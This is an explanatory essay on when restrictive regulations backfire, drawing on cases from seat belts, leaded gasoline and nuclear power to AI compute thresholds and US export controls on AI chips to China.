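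Regulators have made some adjustments. Under EU guidelines from July 2025, developers should count the compute they use to generate artificial training data toward a model's training total. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold. California counts compute from later rounds of training, and a state agency must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. New York enacted a frontier AI law in December 2025 and agreed to bring it closer to California's. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a federal order that had required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

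None of these changes counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. But a threshold that misses some dangerous models hasn't necessarily backfired, since the law might have covered none without it. It would backfire only if it led developers to build something more dangerous than they would have otherwise. Developers who keep models small to avoid the rules could conceivably do this, because small models are cheaper to run and easier to copy, but developers already want cheaper models for commercial reasons.

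Ito and Sallee's method suggests a way to test whether developers are designing around the thresholds. If they are, models should cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and the cluster should move if the threshold does. The test would be difficult because few models are that size and many developers don't publish their training compute.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When a government bans one AI product, users may switch to another or try to get around the ban. Researchers have studied how people in Italy responded when the country's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023.

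Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about 50 percent less likely to release a finished version of their software. Output then recovered. The drop was from a low base, since only about 2.4 percent of these developers made a release on a typical day. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

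Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced these results with a larger version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. The ban had no consistent effect on experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT, which often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time, had been slowing novices down. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. The studies measure output differently, and together they don't establish whether the ban raised or lowered it.

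Researchers more widely agree that some Italians tried to get around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose after the ban began, and the 2023 study found an increase in the use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. But searches don't show how many people went on to use ChatGPT, and the figures cover all internet users, not just developers.

People who got around the ban were using the same product, with the same privacy risks, so *k* was about 1. The ban could not have increased the harm unless it attracted many new users. Before the regulator let the service return, OpenAI also gave users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. If those changes improved privacy, the ban achieved some of its purpose even though some people got around it. AI models have improved so much since 2023 that the studies are weak evidence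 of how a similar ban would affect programmers now.

### Local bans on police facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, and other cities followed. Most of these bans cover only a city's own agencies. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police elsewhere to run searches for them. Austin's officers had received results from at least 13 such searches since the city's ban in 2020. They would probably have run far more with their own system, so the ban most likely reduced use. But the city may find it harder to monitor searches run by other departments.

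New Orleans is a more worrying case. The city banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to use it to identify specific suspects in violent crimes. The *Post* reported in 2025 that officers had also been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned faces in public places. Live scanning is more intrusive than the searches the city had approved, which start with one photograph, because it affects everyone who walks past, and the police were using it with less public oversight.

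This counts as a backfire only if the ordinance led the police to rely on the private network. They may have wanted live alerts anyway, since an ordinary search can't show where a suspect is now. Researchers could test this by comparing how often police use private camera networks in cities with and without limits on facial recognition, but departments would have to disclose uses that some have kept quiet.

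## How often do restrictive rules backfire, and how often do they work?

Nobody seems to have systematically estimated how often restrictive rules backfire. To do so, researchers would have to sample rules without knowing how they turned out, then estimate what would have happened without each rule. The famous cases, by contrast, are known because someone noticed a surprising result and wrote about it.

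Suppose governments pass 1,000 restrictions and 50 of them backfire. If researchers write about 80 percent of the backfires but only 10 percent of the other rules, they will publish 40 studies of backfires and 95 studies of the other rules. Someone who read them all would think that about 30 percent of restrictions backfire, when the true figure is 5 percent.

Studies that look to history for lessons about AI can mislead if they examine only failed laws. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, with older laws that it classes as failures. It concludes that rules for new technologies succeed only if they draw on technical expertise, have central oversight and can adapt. To support that conclusion, it would also need to examine laws that succeeded.

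The article's examples of laws that caused unintended harm include Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person on foot to carry a red flag ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and set a speed limit of two miles per hour in towns. The Act's harms may well have outweighed its benefits, but it held the technology back, so it backfired only if it made the roads more dangerous.

Even rules that seem to have backfired often lost only part of their intended effect. China's bitcoin ban probably reduced emissions, for example, and the rush to buy trucks before 2007 only delayed the benefits of the new standard. On relocation, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. A review of many studies is better evidence of the usual result than a list of striking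 cases, although this one covers only environmental rules and doesn't count backfires.

### Hirschman and the rhetoric of unintended consequences

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that reforms backfire far less often than people claim. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which he expanded into a 1991 book, describes three arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. The perversity argument is that a reform will backfire, worsening the problem it is supposed to solve. The futility argument is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved.

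The perversity argument appeals to critics because it lets them oppose a reform while sharing its goal. Critics of England's Poor Laws held that relief for the poor created more poverty, and Charles Murray made much the same argument about American welfare programs in 1984. Hirschman, however, gave several reasons to think that perverse effects are uncommon. Some side effects are welcome, and some policies leave little room for harmful ones. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. When a side effect does work against a policy, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Governments also revise their policies repeatedly, which gives them chances to notice and correct perverse effects.

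Hirschman had come across a false claim of this kind in Colombia. A 1936 land law was meant to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts said it had led landowners to evict them. He went through the historical record and found that the law had achieved several useful things and that its reputation was undeserved.

American steamboat laws support his point about correction, though correction was slow. Congress passed a vague inspection law in 1838 and a more detailed one in 1852. Local officials enforced the second law unevenly, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, an overloaded boat with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed about 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, 33 years after its first attempt. Correction is less likely if the victims live in another country or nobody measures the harm, as with the lead pollution around Mexican battery recyclers.

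*From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) traces how "unintended consequences" became a political argument. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularized the idea in 1936, wrote about unforeseen results, both good and bad. In American politics, the phrase came to mean a harmful result that a critic confidently predicts. Faust searched congressional records and found fewer than 100 uses of it per Congress before the 1990s, but more than 1,000 in each of the two Congresses that sat from 2007 to 2010. Both parties used it, though conservatives and business groups seemed to use it most consistently. The counts show that the argument became popular, but they don't measure how often the predictions were wrong.

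Hirschman didn't count how often rules backfire either. He offered reasons to expect few perverse effects, but critics with a political motive can still be right about a particular rule. Faust accepts that harmful side effects sometimes outweigh a policy's benefits, and asks critics for evidence about the specific policy. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence supports some of these claims but that many are speculation.

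Some reversals have good evidence behind them, such as the rise in heroin deaths after Purdue changed the OxyContin pill. Researchers disagree about how much of the heroin epidemic the change explains, but they base their estimates on comparisons between states, which can't be dismissed as political rhetoric.

### Four technologies that rules held back

Restrictions have slowed or ended the use of several technologies. The four cases below are hand-picked, like any list of backfires, so they can't show how often restrictions work, but they do show what made the restrictions hard to avoid.

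**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98 percent from 1990 levels. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, so a company that moved its factory to one of them would have lost most of its customers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and eventually every country joined.

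Manufacturers first switched to substitutes that did less damage to the ozone layer, and governments later extended the treaty to cover those too. The next generation of substitutes spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Despite the treaty's ban, emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, rose by about a quarter after 2012, and scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities cracked down.

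**Leaded gasoline.** The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Limits on lead in gasoline were a major cause, though other changes, such as the removal of lead solder from food cans, also helped. Refiners couldn't escape the limits by moving abroad, because the limits covered imported gasoline too. From 1975 most new cars also had catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins.

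Some drivers still put leaded fuel in cars designed for unleaded because leaded was cheaper. In March 1985 the government responded by lowering the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90 percent, in two steps that ended the following January. Refiners turned to other additives, including one that polluted groundwater, but none was as harmful to people as lead.

**Genetically engineered crops in Europe.** In 2019 farmers in the EU could legally grow only one genetically engineered crop, a type of corn. They planted about 110,000 hectares of it, less than 0.1 percent of the world total of about 190 million hectares of genetically engineered crops. The restriction was harder to evade because farmers can't move land to another country and officials can test plants in a field. Farmers also had less reason to evade it, since conventional seed was an adequate substitute for most purposes.

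The restrictions did much less to stop Europeans from using engineered crops grown elsewhere. The EU imports about 30 million tons of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly for animal feed, and most of it is genetically engineered. Some of those soybeans would probably have been grown in the Americas even without the restrictions, since soybeans grow well there.

U.S. utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors between 1974 and 1978 and later canceled every one. They placed no more orders for about 30 years. Regulators had been tightening safety and environmental requirements, sometimes for plants already under construction, which made projects slower and more expensive. But demand for electricity was also growing more slowly and interest rates were high, so the rules were only part of the cause. Utilities couldn't avoid the rules by building in another state, because every reactor needed a federal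 license. They also couldn't easily import large amounts of electricity.

They could build coal plants, however. Our World in Data puts deaths from coal at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and deaths from nuclear power at 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If coal replaced just 1 percent of the nuclear power that utilities never built, then for each terawatt-hour lost:

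offset ratio = (0.01 × 25) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8

By this measure, rules that held back nuclear power probably increased harm overall. The calculation uses the death rate of reactors that operated under strict rules, and looser rules might have led to more accidents. It also leaves out waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. But coal is so much deadlier that the conclusion would hold even if the nuclear figure were much too low. Nuclear power is therefore both a case where rules successfully restricted a technology and one where they probably backfired by increasing harm.

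### Do safer cars lead to more dangerous driving?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. If it usually cancelled the benefit of safety rules, many of those rules would be useless or harmful. Economists have tested this most thoroughly with cars.

In 1966 the US government began to require seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded by driving more recklessly. He estimated that crashes became more frequent but less deadly for the people inside the car, so total deaths hardly changed. That is an offset ratio of about 1, so even by his estimate the rules were closer to useless than to harmful overall, though pedestrians were worse off because they faced more crashes and gained no protection.

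It takes a large change in behavior to cancel the benefit of a seat belt. Suppose 80 of every 100 road deaths are people in cars and 20 are pedestrians or cyclists. If everyone in a car starts wearing a belt that cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45 percent, and the number of crashes is multiplied by *c*, then:

total deaths = (80 × 0.55 × *c*) + (20 × *c*) = 64*c*

Deaths return to 100 only if wearing belts makes drivers cause about 56 percent more crashes (*c* ≈ 1.56).

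Later studies mostly found a smaller offset than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and points out that his critics accept the idea of an offset but disagree about its size.

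Laws that require people to wear seat belts provide a better test, because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the government's estimate, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the comparison to 2019 and found that deaths of people in cars fell by 5 to 9 percent in states that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt.

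If seat belts made people drive more dangerously, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Most of the analyses by Anderson and colleagues showed no such rise. A few did, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so the study doesn't rule out some increase in dangerous driving. These results don't suggest that the laws increased total deaths.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) think in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that compensation matters more than these results imply. Crash tests and police reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states suggest about 10 percent. Maheshri and Winston argue that the higher figures are misleading because they ignore how people drive and because cautious drivers are more likely to wear belts.

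Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that a seat belt law reduces risk only for the people it persuades to start wearing a belt. If it persuades 20 people in every 100, and a belt cuts each wearer's risk by 45 percent, total deaths will fall by roughly 10 percent even if nobody drives differently.

The size of the offset may also depend on the device. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier work with Fred Mannering, which found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. NHTSA, which writes the vehicle safety standards, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that together they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That estimate is probably too high if the agency's methods miss changes in driving. But even if the true number were a fifth as large, the standards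 would have saved more than 170,000 lives.

### Strict rules that make a technology trusted

A rule can increase the use of a technology by persuading people that it is safe. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, the largest companies came to support federal inspection, which Congress made mandatory in 1906. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, they hoped inspection would win back customers. They also favored it because taxpayers would fund the inspections and smaller competitors would find the rules harder to meet.

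Strict approval can also keep a useful product off the market. Peltzman studied a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. He concluded in 1973 that the harm from the resulting delays far exceeded any benefit, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Unintended Consequences*. A strict rule speeds adoption only if the trust it creates benefits users and companies more than the delay harms them.

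Genetic engineering is a common example of a field where a strict rule may have helped. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. Most researchers complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

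Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted such work and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that banned experiments in the highest risk category and applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including private ones that the guidelines did not otherwise bind.

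The rules did lead some scientists to move their work or switch methods. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to a high-security laboratory in England to try to copy the human insulin gene, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for the work. The team lost the race to scientists working with Genentech, a California company, who had built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines treated a gene made this way more leniently than one copied from human cells. Neither response seems to have made the research more dangerous.

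Cambridge then became one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found in Switzerland, opened there in the early 1980s, and many other companies followed. Supporters of the ordinance argue that it attracted these companies by settling the political dispute. Companies knew what they had to do to get approval in Cambridge, whereas in another town they might have built a laboratory and then faced a public campaign to close it.

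That explanation is plausible but unproven. Companies had strong reasons to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the local law required. Investors also became more interested in biotechnology everywhere after 1980, when the US Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms and Congress made it easier for universities to own inventions from federally funded research. The San Francisco Bay Area grew into a comparable center, and Genentech started there in 1976, before Cambridge passed its ordinance. A convincing study would compare towns equally close to major universities, some with such rules and some without, but there are very few such towns.

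The history shows that rapid growth was possible under a strict local rule. That growth isn't in itself a backfire, because the council wanted to make research safer, not reduce it.

### When is a backfire likely?

Five conditions make a backfire more likely. The table gives a case where each was present and one where it was weak or absent.

| Condition | Present | Weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| A close substitute that the rule doesn't cover | Heroin, for people dependent on OxyContin | Ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs, which governments later brought under the treaty |
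| An activity that moves easily | Bitcoin mining | Nuclear power |
| A more harmful alternative | Coal, in place of nuclear power | Unleaded gasoline, in place of leaded |
| Long notice | The 2007 truck standard, which the government finalized six years ahead | The 1985 cut in lead, which began within four months |
| Weak enforcement | CFC-11 in eastern China after 2012 | Engineered crops in European fields |

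A restriction is most dangerous when many people will switch or move and the alternative is also much worse, as with heroin. Either condition alone is rarely enough to make a restriction backfire. For example, a substitute three times as harmful doesn't raise total harm if only 20 percent of users switch to it.

Long notice before a rule takes effect mainly changes when people act, unless the rush to beat the deadline adds activity that would otherwise never have happened. Weak enforcement by itself tends to make a rule useless. Weak enforcement is more dangerous if careful suppliers obey the rule and leave the market to careless ones, because the remaining activity then does more harm per unit. A backfire usually requires several of these conditions at once, so it is probably much less common than a partial offset, though no one has the data to say by how much.

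## Did export controls on AI chips speed up China's own industry?

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it rarely granted one. This was the largest attempt any government has made to slow another country's AI. Critics argue that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese companies to build their own chips.

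The claim that export controls sped up China's industry could refer to its chipmaking or to the capability of its AI models. Progress in chipmaking means making more and better AI chips and depending less on foreign tools and parts. The controls could have helped Chinese chipmakers, who face less competition from Nvidia at home, while holding back Chinese AI developers, who have to use worse chips or fewer of them.

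### What the government restricted, and why

*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's access to advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. If Chinese companies now make more of those chips than they would have otherwise, the controls have backfired as a way to limit chip production, whatever happened to AI models. However, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are mainly about AI, not semiconductors. On that view, extra Chinese chips matter only if they leave Chinese developers with more computing power in total.

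BIS has revised the limits repeatedly. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with the connections between chips slowed to just under the limit. Japanese carmakers similarly added weight to their cars to qualify for an easier fuel-economy target. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory as well, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A month later BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

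In January 2026, the US government loosened the controls by starting to review license applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The main chip to benefit was Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The Federal Register rule limits exports to 50 percent of the product's American sales and requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment.

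Then the Chinese government restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

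The American rules tightened again on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese customers from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries." As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022 that researchers use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

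12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

### Buying before the deadline

Buyers need notice to stock up before a rule takes effect, and the October 2022 rule gave almost none, since all of it took effect within two weeks. But buyers could see later rules coming. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, two months before the US government banned the A800 and H800. *The Information* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the US government blocked those sales for about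 three months. Companies would probably have placed some of these orders anyway, because demand for AI chips was soaring everywhere.

China's spending on chip-making equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines, introduced their own limits in 2023, so buyers had reason to order before each set of limits took effect. But much of the money went on machines for making older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly don't cover.

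Stockpiled chipmaking machines weaken the controls for longer than stockpiled chips do, because a chip is out of date within a few years, while a machine can go on making new chips for a decade or more.

Stockpiled parts also make China's chip industry look more independent than it is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026. The table divides them by the memory they use.

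| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or acquired despite the controls | 510,000 |
| Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips will have high-bandwidth memory from a Chinese supplier. Huawei's best chip of 2025 also contained processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. By the end of 2025, smugglers had also brought an estimated 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power into China, about a third of the country's total, though Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

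### Using chips outside China

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. Megaspeed International, for example, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips for its Southeast Asian data centers and rented the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

Some companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* says this was possible for about a year, until May 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that such sales had needed a license since November 2023. It had become unclear whether this requirement still applied, partly because the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 moved it to a different provision and officials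 then announced that they would not enforce the new rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that the guidance let data centers keep using chips they had already received without a license.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if providers track the figure, they do not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its policy unless providers identify their customers.

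Renting chips abroad weakens the controls but can't reverse their effect. A chip in Malaysia trains a model as well as the same chip in Shanghai, and without the controls, Chinese companies could have used chips in both places. Renting also doesn't help Chinese chipmakers and, if anything, reduces their sales.

### Switching to Huawei

US export controls both help and hurt China's chip industry. The limits on Nvidia's sales give Chinese designers customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, but those designers can supply fewer chips because the controls also cover chipmaking tools and memory. Without the controls on tools and memory, the limits on Nvidia would protect Huawei much as a tariff would.

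Chinese buyers would have little reason to choose Huawei if they could buy freely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT will cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much computation per dollar and has more mature software. The Huawei chip is more competitive for work that depends mainly on memory speed, because the two chips move data to and from memory equally fast per dollar. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

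Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

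More orders can't raise Huawei's output much in the short run because the company doesn't have enough memory. If it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls also deny Chinese factories the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei has tried to compensate by linking hundreds of weaker chips into one system. It also plans to stack circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

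Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. This is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Doing more with less

Shortages also encourage developers to get more out of the chips they have, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s and wrote code to work around the slow connections between them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Chinese companies also adapted by processing users' requests in large batches and by running the two stages of answering a request (reading the prompt and writing the reply) on separate chips.

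For this to make Chinese models better than they would have been without the controls, the extra efficiency has to exceed the loss of computing power. In simplified form:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency

If the controls leave a Chinese developer with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have, they speed up its progress only if the shortage makes its methods more than four times as efficient as they would have been. Epoch AI estimated that compute needs halve every eight months, so a fourfold gain normally takes 16 months. American developers make those gains too, so the shortage would have to produce a fourfold gain beyond the normal pace, and Chinese companies would have to keep it to themselves. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers with far more chips could copy them.

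### How far behind are Chinese models?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. The Chinese models came close but did not fully catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap for models whose weights anyone can download, which include the leading Chinese ones. For each model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

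DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind American models at its release in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights. A month later, on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model and was 93 days behind. The three releases suggest that the gap has narrowed, but they are too few to establish a trend. American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

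The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 on a different general index that month, ahead of several leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

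None of these gaps directly measures the controls' effect. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford. A developer's lag therefore depends on much more than its access to chips. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by learning from published research and by training on the answers of American models, but neither would give them the computing power to serve millions of customers.

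### The case that the controls backfired

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the motivation and government support to develop faster. He lobbied President Trump to allow more sales, arguing that American companies would hold back Chinese competitors by competing with them abroad. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who similarly predict that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

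Nvidia and the Chinese government both have an interest in looser controls. Nvidia loses billions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese government wants other countries to think the controls are futile. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and software. Those improvements will outlast the controls, just as new farm inventions continued for at least 15 years after the bracero program ended.

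The fall in Nvidia's market share is weak evidence, though. If Chinese companies buy 90 fewer Nvidia chips and 20 more from Huawei, Nvidia's share falls steeply, but Chinese developers have 70 fewer chips.

### The case that the controls bind

Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes how several Chinese AI leaders played down the chances of overtaking the United States in January 2026. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at 20 percent or less, and said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win government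 support or excuse a weak model, but admitting one also makes their companies look worse to customers and investors.

Their behavior fits these complaints. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still relied mostly on Western hardware to answer users. According to WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips by 2025. That may be changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

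China's share of the world's AI computing power is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a count of where chips have ended up since 2022, with about 10 percent going to China and 72 percent to the United States. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices probably explain some of that difference, but a company short of chips also can't serve as many customers.

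### What would have happened without the controls?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip fund of about $20 billion in 2014 and a larger one in 2019. Huawei released its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, and by mid-2022 SMIC was already making chips with features of about 7 nanometers, close to the most advanced it makes today, so the controls can't explain all of Huawei's growth since 2022. But some of the earlier effort was a response to American pressure, because the United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019. The government added a third fund of about $47 billion in 2024, and the controls may have made it larger.

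Even if the controls had caused all of Huawei's production, China would probably still have less computing power than without them. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. The controls reduce China's computing power if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought more than this share of Nvidia's output:

0.88 million ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8 percent

Before the controls, China accounted for a fifth or more of Nvidia's data center sales. If its share had stayed at 20 percent, Chinese companies would have bought the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026. Huawei's whole output would replace only about 19 percent of that.

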